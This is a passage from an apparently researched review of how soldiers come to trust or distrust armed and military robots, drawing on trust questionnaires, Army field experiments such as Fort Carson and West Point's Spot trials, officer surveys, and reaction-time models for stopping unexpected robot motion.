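The scale is poorly suited to weapons. One of its distrust statements is that the system's actions "will have a harmful or injurious outcome". A gunner who completely trusts a machine gun might agree, because the gun is meant to harm the enemy, but the scale would count her answer as distrust.

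*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports evidence that supports the scale. In an online study, 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Those who read about good performance gave much higher trust ratings, and the ratings predicted whether participants said they would use the system. In a second study of 270 people, ratings were also higher when the system behaved more fairly. Participants in both studies only read descriptions and stated intentions, so the results do not show what they would do with a real machine. Researchers who need to measure trust repeatedly can now use a three-statement version of the scale, which interrupts the work less.

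Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, published in 2016, avoids some of these problems. It is specific to robots and has 40 items, with a shorter version of 14. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully or malfunction. These percentages are more useful for judging calibration than a total of 48 out of 84 because they are easier to compare with the robot's actual record. A single answer for the whole robot would still hide the difference between roads and woodland.

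The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), published in 2020, has nine statements. Some concern how well the system performs, and the others concern whether the user understands what it does and its limits. Separating the two is useful for armed robots because an operator who rates the robot's performance high but her understanding of it low may be content with it until its software moves it in a way she did not foresee.

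### What behaviour adds

Researchers can also record how often operators take over, how long they look at the screen, and what they do when the robot makes a mistake. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on remotely driven ground robots, recommends measuring collision rates, interventions and workload as well as how accurately the robot reads the terrain.

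Feng and colleagues also propose measuring how far operator and robot agree about which ground is safe to cross. One measure compares their limits, such as the steepest slope each would accept. If the operator's limit is 20 degrees, the software's is 30, and the scale covers 40, the 10-degree difference is a quarter of the scale and the agreement is 0.75. On a 25-degree slope, this robot would keep climbing when its operator expected it to stop. Such a measure could identify likely surprises before anyone drives the route, though the researchers call their set of measures preliminary.

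Researchers also have to interpret operators' behaviour. Suppose two operators each take over on ten trips out of a hundred, one on the ten trips when the robot was about to fail and the other at random. Only the first operator's reliance matches what the robot can do. Researchers therefore have to know whether each intervention was necessary and why it happened, since an operator may take over because she is bored, likes driving or has orders to do so.

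Questionnaires can help explain why operators behave as they do. In one US Army gunnery experiment with armed robotic vehicles, crews reported low to moderate trust and did many tasks by hand, according to *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. The trust scores make distrust a more plausible reason for the manual work, though unfamiliar controls could explain both the scores and the manual work.

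### The Armaments Center study

Most of these questionnaires came from studies of civilians or of young service members with little field experience. In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up a centre to develop better measures of calibrated trust, and it gave the work on AI-enabled weapons to a behavioural laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey. The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*).

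| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Wargamed two attacks with and without armed robots |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone and watched live drops |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and armed quadruped |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Tried new systems in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a quadruped and mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
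| Live-fire event | 24 | Used a drone (18 soldiers) or an armed quadruped (6) |

In the table-top exercise, soldiers fought each scenario first with no robots, then with the four quadrupeds (four-legged robots that carry a gun) and five armed drones that the Army might have by 2030, and then with the larger numbers it might have by 2040. In the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon answered trust questions at four points, which is a good way to see how trust changes with use: before training on their drone, after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions.

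Equipment failures cut the live-fire event short. The laboratory had put the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, which would have allowed a direct test of whether trust followed performance. But all three drones broke, ending the exercise. Six other soldiers trained with the quadruped and had planned to fire it at fixed targets, but it malfunctioned after only four of them had adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice.

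Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point on soldiers' trust. The breakages are evidence about the drones' reliability, but their effect on trust is harder to judge because the paper gives no trust scores from before or after. A soldier might trust the drone less because it broke, or might attribute the failure to its being a prototype.

The laboratory also wrote its own questionnaire, with advice from an experienced major and a sergeant at West Point. Soldiers said whether they would prefer an AI system or a fellow soldier (a "battle buddy") for jobs such as giving covering fire, guarding a flank or avoiding friendly fire. They answered with five-point ratings, true-or-false choices and short written explanations.

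The laboratory then ran a factor analysis on data from the mock battles, the integration event and the virtual environment. The analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, produced four factors. The first covered whether the device works and follows the mission plan, the second covered negligence and danger, and the third covered how the device compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because its questions were favourable to trust but counted negatively in the model. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and suggested that confusing questions, or questions that asked two things at once, might partly explain the problem.

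They were right to doubt it, though the first two factors look sensible. They resemble the trust and distrust groups that Wright and colleagues found, and an armed robot can easily score high on both. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of slides by the laboratory's lead researcher from March 2025, lists only these two. The small sample may also be part of the problem. The three events involved only 67 soldiers, and repeating the questionnaires only adds more answers from the same people.

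The "battle buddy" comparison may itself have been a mistake. The same laboratory surveyed soldiers between December 2023 and September 2024, with up to 140 answering each questionnaire. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that soldiers expected autonomous weapons to be useful but did not regard them as possible battle buddies or substitutes for people. A soldier could trust a robot to do a narrow job, just as he might trust his rifle, and still prefer a human beside him.

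In the surveys, some soldiers doubted that the weapons would be safe for friendly troops, and some answers implied that soldiers would have to stay close and be more watchful to make sure the system was working. The slides quote one soldier's advice to designers: "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". A smaller group said how confident the AI would have to be before they acted on its output, and the average was 70 to 80%. This figure is very rough because only 22 soldiers answered one of the two questionnaires on this and 10 answered the other. The laboratory also admitted that some questions were hard to read and did not clearly separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons.

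The recordings may be the most valuable data, because they could show whether soldiers who reported high trust watched their machines less. Researchers spent a month with soldiers before, during and after the mock battles, with microphones on commanders and operators and cameras on the operators' uniforms. In 2025 the laboratory was still collecting and analysing data, and it does not appear to have published the full analysis since.

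### Can a trust score predict a stop?

A commander cannot tell from a trust score whether a soldier will stop a robot in time, so measuring trust arguably matters little for safety. The soldier's opinion of the robot affects only some of the steps between the start of a movement and the halt. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues note that trust may not perfectly predict even whether people rely on a technology or obey its alarms.

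An experiment described by Lee and See gives reason for caution about choosing operators by questionnaire. The researchers measured people's general tendency to trust automation, using a scale they expected to identify those prone to complacency, or checking too little. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%. An army that used this scale to reject the most trusting candidates might reject the better monitors. However, the scale measured a general tendency, and trust in a particular robot may work differently.

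Trust scores are more useful when researchers combine them with observed behaviour. Lee and See describe a study that tracked operators' trust over time in a simulated process plant. An equation for the changes in trust accounted for 60 to 86% of the variation in how much the operators relied on the automatic controllers. If an operator's trust score rises from week to week while they look at the screen less and less, a trainer has a reason to step in, even though neither measurement would be alarming alone.

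This seems right, but it shows only that trust can help predict reliance. Choosing between manual and automatic control of a plant is much slower than stopping a turret. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to record an operator's trust and where she was looking, make the robot move unexpectedly under safe conditions, and time her response. The Armaments Center's virtual environment would be a sensible place to try this, since it already recorded performance and reliance alongside trust questionnaires.

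## How soldiers come to trust or distrust a robot

Most soldiers have an opinion of a robot before they touch it, perhaps because they know the manufacturer or have heard what another platoon thought of it. Working with the robot then confirms or changes that opinion. How much it changes depends on how well the robot performs, but also on training, crewmates' opinions, and what the soldier could lose if the robot fails.

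### The robot's performance

A robot's performance matters most to whether people trust it, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011). The meta-analysis pooled ten papers that measured how strongly trust correlated with another factor, and eleven that compared groups of people who had dealt with different robots or worked in different conditions.

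| Influence on trust | Correlation with trust | Difference between groups (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's other attributes, such as its appearance | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| The task, team and surroundings | 0.11 | 0.47 |

A correlation of 0 means trust and the factor are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average trust, in standard deviations. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means the average person with the better robot trusted it more than about 76% of the people with the worse robot trusted theirs.

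The 0.71 for performance comes from only two experiments, though their results were close (0.71 and 0.74). The figure for the person, −0.02, is much less reliable. It also comes from two experiments, but their results were +0.01 and −0.88. Those average −0.02 only if the second experiment had about 7 of the 202 participants, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. Hancock and colleagues warned that they had found too few studies of training, experience and personality to conclude that these factors do not matter.

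Hancock and other colleagues updated the analysis in 2021, in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, and this time the person did matter. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a preprint that builds a computer model on the update, lists its correlations as 0.60 for the robot's performance, 0.45 for its other attributes, 0.27 for the person's ability and 0.22 for the person's other characteristics. If the preprint has copied these correctly, performance is still the strongest influence, and the estimates for the robot have roughly doubled. (On the correlation scale, the 2011 experiments come to about 0.33 for performance and 0.23 for attributes.)

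The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, which are a poor guide to how much a particular soldier's trust will change. Comparing a good robot with a terrible one produces a bigger effect than comparing two decent ones, and the researchers choose how badly the worse robot performs. Many of the robots in the 2011 analysis were social or household machines, and in nearly all the studies, people reported their trust only once, after a single session.

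For the operator of a remote machine, performance includes the radio link. Navickienė (2026), in *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, interviewed six Lithuanians who operate military drones. They stressed stable communications, a steady video signal and the control range, which affected how the pilot felt. Some said they lose trust in equipment that does not perform as its manufacturer declared. By that standard, a drone that reaches its advertised range of five kilometres may earn more trust than one that reaches seven but was advertised at ten.

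Navickienė concluded from six interviews with experienced operators that situational factors, such as weather and signal quality, account for the greatest variation in trust. The interviews did not measure how much trust varied, so they cannot show this. They do show what these operators worry about, and most of these concerns would apply to a ground robot.

### Training and hands-on use

Researchers added Spot, a four-legged robot, to the summer field training of 357 West Point cadets, in a study that Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe for the Modern War Institute. About three-quarters of the cadets had never used a robot in military training, and the researchers spent only a couple of minutes explaining Spot's features. The cadets could then use it or ignore it.

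They could give Spot spoken orders, such as to crouch behind a tree. A researcher steered Spot by remote control so that it seemed to obey on its own. This kept software faults from affecting the results.

When some cadets had to raid a group of buildings, many of their platoons sent the robot Spot ahead to scout, while others kept it as a backup or abandoned it. Spot climbed stairs, cleared rooms and once walked through a tripwire that would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty. Even so, most of these cadets didn't trust the robot enough to give it a job until the exercise was almost over.

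Other cadets had to hike through thick woodland to attack an enemy vehicle. Some were keen at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator, but they gave up on it after finding that it was noisy, slower than they were and hesitant on rough ground.

Segars and Rovira describe the raid as a case of building trust and the attack as a case of losing it, but the second description is doubtful. The cadets in the woods could have fully trusted Spot within its abilities and still have left it behind, because a loud, slow scout is little use on a long approach march. Their complaints were accurate, and dropping the robot was arguably good calibration. The article gives no trust scores for the two missions, so the contrast depends on what cadets said and did.

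The raid is better evidence that time with a robot builds trust, although the cadets also saw the robot succeed. Practice gives soldiers more chances to see how a robot performs, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of performance. The Lithuanian operators wanted regular training hours and enough time with one system to specialize in it. This is difficult if an army replaces its robots every few months, as it may have to in wartime.

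Soldiers can learn to operate a robot much faster than they learn to trust it. In a simulated gunnery exercise at West Point, cadets served as drivers and gunners for an armed robotic vehicle and picked up the basics "with minimal training time", according to a U.S. Army news release. The soldiers at Fort Carson, whose experiment is described below, had substantial training in simulators and then on the real vehicles, but were still slow to use the automation. The real vehicles broke down and fired live ammunition, which may explain much of the difference.

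Major Daniel Yurkovich, a Marine Corps officer, has proposed a more demanding kind of practice. He argued in a Naval Postgraduate School paper that infantry Marines will mistrust AI systems if they cannot understand them or train with them daily. iHLS's *Enhancing Trust in Manned-Unmanned Teams* describes his solution as letting Marines help train the software in a simulator, by trying inputs and seeing how its behaviour changes. Yurkovich claimed only that this has "the potential" to improve trust. It could also produce too much trust, since people may overrate a machine they helped to make. But a Marine who has watched the software fail in the simulator would at least know some of the conditions in which it fails.

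### Understanding why it acts

The Lithuanian operators consider it especially important to know what the drone will do if it loses communications. If they know it will return safely, a lost signal is only an inconvenience. This knowledge does not make the drone more reliable, but it lets operators tell a planned response from a fault.

That knowledge is even more useful with ground robots, because people may be standing near them. An operator who knows that her robot retraces its route when the link drops can warn the soldiers behind it. If she does not know, she will probably trust the robot less after it does this, even though it is working as designed.

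Understanding how a robot works can also lower soldiers' trust in it, and sometimes it should. A crew that has seen a turret hold still for a month may feel comfortable in front of it until a mechanic explains that only software holds it in place. The turret has not changed, but the crew now has a better reason to isolate the motor before loading.

### The Fort Carson experiment

The US Army tested armed robotic vehicles with soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Ralph Brewer and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory report the results in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. The soldiers commanded the robotic vehicles from inside modified armoured fighting vehicles. Eight soldiers from one platoon trained as operators, who drove the robots, or as gunners, who fired the robots' weapons. Four more ran the two crewed vehicles.

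Four robotic-vehicle crews each fired live ammunition in seven engagements. Experienced evaluators timed how quickly each crew hit its targets and scored each engagement out of 100, with 70 needed to qualify. Three crews scored totals of 600, 685 and 684 out of 700. (The third crew's engagement scores add up to 689, not the printed 684, and the printed average also fits 689.) The fourth crew, the least experienced, scored 299 because it was slow to find and destroy its targets. Altogether, the crews qualified in 23 of their 28 engagements.

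The soldiers rated the robotic vehicle on four qualities, from 1 (very low agreement) to 7 (very high agreement). Their trust was far lower than these scores would suggest.

| Quality of the robotic vehicle | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Every average is below the neutral score of 4. The operators also had little trust in the cameras and displays that showed them the robot's surroundings, rating them 25.9 out of 100, while the gunners rated them 50.6. These ratings varied widely between individuals, with standard deviations above 30, and faults in the vehicle displays probably contributed.

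The crews shot well with a machine they trusted little, which does not contradict the finding that performance is the main source of trust. The soldiers did many tasks by hand, so the gunnery scores mostly measure how well they used the weapon, not how well the automation worked. A crew that drives and aims manually can score 685 without gaining any reason to trust the software.

The soldiers explained some of their caution in the reviews after each exercise. They worried about safety and reliability, were new to the equipment, and often could not tell why a system had failed. The robot's speed in autonomous mode was also limited, partly for safety, so an operator in a timed gunnery run would have had a good reason to drive by hand even if he trusted the software completely.

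The averages come from very few answers. They are possible only with seven answers from operators and six from gunners, or multiples of those numbers. Only eight soldiers had trained for the two jobs, so some must have answered more than once or in both roles. With seven answers, the average and spread for trustworthiness fit only one set of ratings: five 1s, a 2 and a 4. The operators' distrust was therefore close to unanimous, but changing one rating from 1 to 7 would have raised the average from 1.57 to 2.43.

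The gap between operators and gunners would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02) if each answer came from a different person. Some people must have given more than one answer, so the gap is suggestive at best. It does make sense, though, because the operators dealt directly with the driving functions and the unreliable displays, while the gunners spent their time on a weapon that usually hit its target.

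Brewer and colleagues also transcribed four gunnery runs and counted words about perceiving, such as "look" and "heard". These words made up about 6 to 8% of the talk in most runs and about 4% in the run with the lowest score. In ordinary writing and conversation, they make up 2.7%. The researchers suggest that how often a crew uses such words could indicate how well it is working and perhaps how much its members trust the system. Four transcripts are too few to establish this, and a crew that finds more targets will talk more about seeing them.

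The experiment is a good record of how one platoon reacted to an early prototype, but it can't show how soldiers would feel about a finished vehicle after a year of use. It also doesn't connect each crew's score with that crew's trust ratings, so readers can't tell whether the crew that scored 299 distrusted the robot more than the others did.

### The word of crewmates

The gunners at Fort Carson gave their lowest rating to the robot's autonomous driving, although they did not use it. The average and spread of their scores are consistent with four 1s, a 3 and a 5. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners.

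This is plausible because the gunner sat with the operator, could probably hear him complain, and could see him choose to drive by hand. The gunner had never tried the function himself, so it would be sensible for him to treat the operator as his best available source. West Point cadets reported extremely high trust in one another, and soldiers who trust each other that much presumably take each other's warnings seriously.

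But the operators did not use the autonomous mode much either. If a driver tries it once, dislikes it and says so, four people may soon distrust it because of that one trial. Each may then take the others' agreement as further evidence, even though all their opinions rest on the same trial.

The gunners' answers have other possible explanations. Soldiers trained as "operators/gunners", so some gunners may have driven on another run and formed their own view. The robot also had well-known technical problems, and a gunner could have seen for himself how slowly it moved in autonomous mode. Researchers could design a better experiment by asking the gunners for their opinion before they met the driver, then pairing some with an enthusiastic driver and others with a sceptical one.

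Soldiers may give more weight to a leader's opinion. When the cadets at West Point first saw Spot, a platoon leader asked sarcastically, "What can it do?" and the others laughed. A cadet who thought the robot might be useful would have had to say so in front of a group that had just dismissed it. The Lithuanian operators also mentioned trust in their assistant or colleague, and wanted commanders who support them and tolerate mistakes. An operator who expects punishment for crashing a drone has a reason to avoid its less familiar functions, even if he trusts them.

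Hancock and colleagues write that soldiers have left some robots in the box without trying them, often because of what they had heard or because the robots looked too complicated. A bad reputation like this is hard to correct because soldiers would have to use the robot to change their minds.

Whether distrust should spread from one robot to another depends on what went wrong. A design flaw that makes a turret swing unintentionally could affect every robot with that turret, so soldiers in other units should hear about it quickly. If the turret swings because shrapnel cut a cable, the robot beside it is as safe as before. In a process-control experiment that Lee and See describe, operators distrusted only the faulty controller, but those controllers worked independently. Soldiers who hear only that "the robot moved by itself" can't tell which kind of fault caused it, so they may reasonably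 avoid all the robots until someone finds the cause.

### The stakes

An operator may send a robot to fetch water but refuse to let it carry a wounded friend. She may expect it to fail once in 100 trips at either job, but a failure that would only delay the water could kill her friend.

The same pattern may exist in air support. In research published in 2017, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that soldiers who direct aircraft from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024).

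Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel, then tested which features of an AI-enabled weapon make officers trust it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the US military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a hypothetical war in which US forces used a new AI-enabled technology, and rated their trust in working with it on a scale from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including how much a human supervised the system and how precise it was, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

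The officers trusted a system more if it was precise, did not kill, and had a human supervising it. Their trust fell sharply when a system carried out lethal strikes autonomously. They also preferred systems that protected civilians and friendly troops, contributed to the mission, and complied with international law. They still preferred systems that complied with international law even when they read that China or Russia was adopting similar weapons. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system without an accountable human. A few soldiers in the Armaments Center's surveys wanted only 70 to 80% confidence on average before acting on an AI's output, but they would still have been making the decision themselves.

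Lushenko collected over 800 ratings, but they came from fewer than 100 officers, who, as he stresses, did not represent the wider military. A more serious problem is that the officers rated descriptions of systems. They could read that a system was precise, while an operator in the field has to find out whether it is, often from a handful of missions.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the same kind of survey to nearly 500 officer cadets across the United States. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with AI, and they accepted more misidentified targets if the system contributed enough to the mission. This may be because they grew up with computers, or because they had never had to answer for a strike that killed the wrong people. Some may become more cautious once they have.

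Australian cadets seem to have been less willing, at least with fully autonomous weapons. A survey of 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, published in the Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs, found that "a significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy alongside such weapons (quoted in GovExec, 2020). Safety, accuracy, reliability and less harm to civilians and their own side were the most persuasive benefits, ahead of saving money.

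iHLS concluded from this survey that frontline personnel are more apprehensive than their commanders. The survey cannot support that, because the cadets were not on any front line and the survey did not include their commanders. Lushenko compared the two groups in the United States and found the opposite. His questions covered many kinds of system, however, including supervised and non-lethal ones, so the Australian and American cadets may not disagree as much as it appears.

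Under pressure, soldiers can also come to rely on a robot more than they trust it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) cites research suggesting that mentally demanding surroundings may reduce trust, because people struggle to follow what the robot is doing, while time pressure may make them rely on it too much. Both could happen to the same operator. With a drone overhead and a second robot to watch, she may trust the software less but still let it drive because she has no time to take over.

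### Losing trust and repairing it

Bad experiences with a robot seem to lower trust by more than equally good experiences raise it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* attributes this finding to the 2021 meta-analysis. The Lithuanian operators said their trust drops most in unexpected and critical situations.

This can be reasonable even if it looks like an overreaction, because when failures are rare, one failure is better evidence than one success. Suppose an operator thinks her new robot is equally likely to be a good one, which fails on 1 mission in 100, or a bad one, which fails on 10 in 100. If the first mission succeeds, the chance she has a bad robot falls only from 50% to 48%. If it fails, the chance rises to 91%, and she would then need about 24 successful missions in a row to bring it back to 50%.

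Experience alone repairs trust slowly, and may be too slow to be useful when a fault is dangerous. The crew of the Ukrainian Droid loaded its machine gun 20 times during its six weeks at the crossroads. If a fault had made the turret swing during 1 loading in 100, the crew would have had an 82% chance of never seeing it happen. They would have needed about 300 loadings without a swing to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100.

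Finding and fixing the cause of a failure restores trust much more quickly, provided the soldiers believe the repair worked. A mechanic who shows a crew the broken joint, explains how it moved the turret and demonstrates the new one gives them more reason to discount the old failure than a manufacturer that merely announces a repair. Foster-Miller said it had rewired and resoldered SWORDS, but Fahey still spoke of lost confidence two years after the robot's safety certification. If nobody can find the cause, soldiers are right to stay wary, no matter how many days pass without another failure.

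Researchers have also tried to repair trust by changing how a robot expresses itself. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of older people and assistive robots, cites an experiment in which a robot that apologised for its mistakes and showed more positive emotion gained its users' trust and made them more willing to use it again. An apology may be harmless when a robot fetches the wrong cup, but it would be a mistake in an armed robot because it raises trust without making the next failure less likely. A message such as "left motor overheated, drive disabled" would be far more useful because the operator could check it and decide what to do.

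Armies should not always try to restore trust. If a robot's turret has moved during loading, the crew's new habit of cutting the power first is worth keeping after the repair. Soldiers should come to trust the repaired functions again but remember what they learned from the failure about the robot's other functions.

### Attachment

Some soldiers become fond of their robots. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the US medal for troops wounded or killed by the enemy. The medals more likely show affection, gratitude and a sense of humour than trust, since they suggest that the robot kept getting damaged, not that it was reliable. Hancock and colleagues tell the story as an example of how easily trust can develop. The unit may well have trusted the robot too, because it had taken the blast in place of a person, but the medals are not evidence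 of that.

Julie Carpenter, a researcher at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel from every branch of the US military about their robots (Nature World News, 2013). She wanted to know whether attachment to a robot ever interfered with a mission, which matters because a crew that hesitates to send a favourite robot towards a bomb loses much of the benefit of having one.

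Several of the people she interviewed described the robot more as an extension of its operator than as a companion. One, whom she calls Jeremy, imagined his ideal robot as a human-shaped body that "would be me with remote control", according to The Verge Today's *When robots become friends can emotions cloud decision making*. Another joked that he could tell the operator's attitude by watching how the robot moved. If that is partly true, experienced teammates might recognise a movement that their operator would never make. Recognising one would become harder as software takes over more of the driving, because the robot would move the same way whoever was in charge.

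Making robots more like people or animals seems to increase attachment. Contact's *Study finds soldiers care about robots* reports that Mark Billinghurst of the University of South Australia and James Wen of the US Air Force Academy found that humanising a robot improves the working relationship but also leads military personnel to overvalue the robot. An animal shape can be enough to hold soldiers' attention. Hoijtink and Tröstl, in *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, describe soldiers at a test site in Arizona watching a mine-clearing robot modelled on a stick insect lose one leg after another to the mines, until it was dragging itself forward on the last.

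People may favour an animal shape without being aware of it. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) compared attitudes to Spot and to a tracked ground robot among 113 undergraduates. The students sorted pictures of the robots and pleasant or unpleasant words as fast as they could. They took 877 milliseconds on average when Spot shared a category with the pleasant words, and 939 when the tracked robot did. Researchers read faster sorting in this kind of test as a sign of closer association, in this case between Spot and good things. The difference in times had almost no correlation with the students' answers about robots on two questionnaires.

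The researchers thought that the students might simply like dogs. The lack of correlation is also not very surprising because the questionnaires asked about robots in general, while the sorting task compared two particular robots. None of the students had to depend on either robot, whereas the cadets at West Point had to depend on Spot. Its doglike shape was not enough to win their trust in the woods, where one cadet compared it to "a skittish dog" and wished for a Rottweiler.

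## How quickly people notice and stop an unexpected robot motion

A soldier who distrusts a robot may watch it closely, but she still needs time to see a movement, decide that it is wrong and reach a control, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. Nearly all the experiments that directly time this response used industrial robot arms. The participants could see the arm directly, had a control within easy reach and usually knew that something would go wrong.

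The operator of an armed vehicle watches delayed video, may have to drive and aim at the same time, and may never have seen the robot malfunction. The experimental times therefore show at best how fast the operator might respond in good conditions. The steps from seeing to stopping are the same as in the experiments, and most factors probably affect response times in the same direction. If poor light slows someone watching a robot arm, it should also slow someone watching a turret. The results apply most directly to people working beside the robot, such as a technician loading its gun, provided they have a stop control.

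### Why researchers tested slow robot arms

A fence usually keeps people away from an industrial robot, but someone has to go inside the fence to program or repair the arm. Programmers stand within the arm's reach and steer it with a teach pendant, a hand-held box of buttons, so that the robot can record each position.

People were adjusting, repairing or programming the machine in 27 of 36 robot-related injuries in Sweden, according to *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots*. In another set of 170 cases, 145 involved one of three motion-control problems, such as sudden unprogrammed motion. The Swedish figure is weaker than it looks because 28 of the 36 accidents involved manual manipulators, which mainly moved material (Helander and Karwan, 1987, *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*). But Beauchamp and Stobbe, in *Review of experimental studies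 on human-robot system situations and their design implications*, also found that reported accidents often involved an unexpected movement caused by equipment failure or human error.

One protection is to make the arm move slowly while someone is near it, but in the 1980s standards bodies disagreed about how slowly. The American standard allowed 25 cm a second, which the International Standards Organization endorsed. Underwriters Laboratories, a US product-testing organisation, proposed six inches (15 cm) a second, and Japanese guidance recommended 14 cm. Helander and Karwan call the 25 cm limit "clearly arbitrary" and say members of the American committees recognised this. Only the Japanese figure seems to have come from an experiment with people.

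### The time available

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide a person's response into three parts:

total time = time to perceive + time to decide + time to move the hand

The person has to finish all three before the arm reaches them. The time available is the distance to the arm divided by its speed, so a programmer whose face is 30 cm from an arm moving at 25 cm a second has 1.2 seconds. She can fail by responding too late or by not responding because she decides nothing is wrong. Helander and colleagues add the probabilities of these two failures to get the overall risk.

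The time before a turning gun turret points at someone depends on the turret's speed and the person's angle from the barrel. If a turret turns toward a soldier at 60 degrees a second and he stands 30 degrees from the line of the barrel, the gun will point at him in half a second. Moving straight away from the turret doesn't give him more time, because the angle stays the same.

### Perceiving the movement

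Perception typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and longer if the movement is hard to see. Helander and colleagues combine everything that affects how easily a movement is seen into one quantity, perceptual discriminability. It depends on the arm's speed, size, direction and contrast with the background, and on what else the person is doing.

Their equation makes perception time fall steeply at first as discriminability rises, and then level off. With their example values, it is

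perception time = 50 + 250 × e^(−x) milliseconds

where x is how far the discriminability exceeds the minimum at which anyone could notice the movement. At the minimum (x = 0), perception takes 300 milliseconds. It takes about 142 when x is 1 and 84 when x is 2, and it never falls below 50. Below the minimum, nobody can reasonably expect the person to notice at all. Helander and Karwan give the example of an operator with her back to the robot. For a remote operator, a movement outside the camera's view would have the same effect.

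The equation can't yet predict how long a particular person will take. Helander and colleagues had not measured how much speed, size, contrast and the other factors each contribute, but they proposed experiments to do so. They describe the model as a framework for laboratory work, and it is most useful for identifying what an experiment needs to measure.

### Deciding whether it is dangerous

In normal operation, a robot arm speeds up, changes direction and sometimes passes close to people, so people can mistake a safe movement for a dangerous one, or the reverse. Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory to describe how people decide which kind they are seeing. The theory treats dangerous movements as the signal and safe movements as noise, and each decision has four possible outcomes.

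| | The person stops the robot | The person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The movement is dangerous | Hit | Miss |
| The movement is safe | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The theory distinguishes between how well an operator can tell dangerous movements from safe ones and how readily she presses the stop button. Suppose one operator stops 90% of dangerous movements and correctly leaves 90% of safe ones alone, while another stops 98% of dangerous movements but leaves only 70% of safe ones alone. Both have almost the same sensitivity, about 2.6. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between how dangerous and safe movements look to the operator on average, measured in standard deviations. The second operator catches more faults because she presses the button on weaker evidence, which also makes her stop the robot needlessly more often.

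How much evidence she should require depends partly on how common dangerous movements are. In the theory, the best threshold is

β = ((1 − p) / p) × g

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous and g compares what is at stake in a safe movement with what is at stake in a dangerous one. β is a ratio of likelihoods. If it is 9, the operator should press only when what she sees is at least nine times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one. With equal stakes (g = 1), β is 9 if one movement in ten is dangerous and 999 if one in a thousand is. If a missed danger is much worse than a needless stop, g is smaller and she should press sooner. Helander and colleagues cite research showing that people choose less extreme thresholds than this formula recommends.

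Because of this effect, laboratory results probably overstate how alert people would be at work. In Helander and colleagues' experiment, three of every 20 to 30 movements went wrong, so with equal stakes β was only about 6 to 9. A gunner who has seen thousands of normal turret movements and no faults has much more reason to assume that an odd movement is harmless. Helander and Karwan warned that frequent dangerous movements in an experiment would soon stop being unexpected.

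They also assume that each person's decision time is constant, because the operator can only press the button or not. This is reasonable for someone holding a teach pendant, but the operator of an armed vehicle might also release the stick, steer away or switch off automatic tracking, and choosing among these could take longer.

### Reaching the button

Fitts' law relates the time for a hand movement to the distance and the size of the target. Helander and colleagues use this version:

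movement time = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the stop button, S is the size of the button, and k is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. If the button is 2.5 cm wide, the hand is 20 cm away and k is 100 milliseconds, the movement takes about 310 milliseconds. Doubling the distance to 40 cm or halving the size of the button adds only about 95 milliseconds. The formula doesn't work for a finger already resting on the button, because it gives a negative time.

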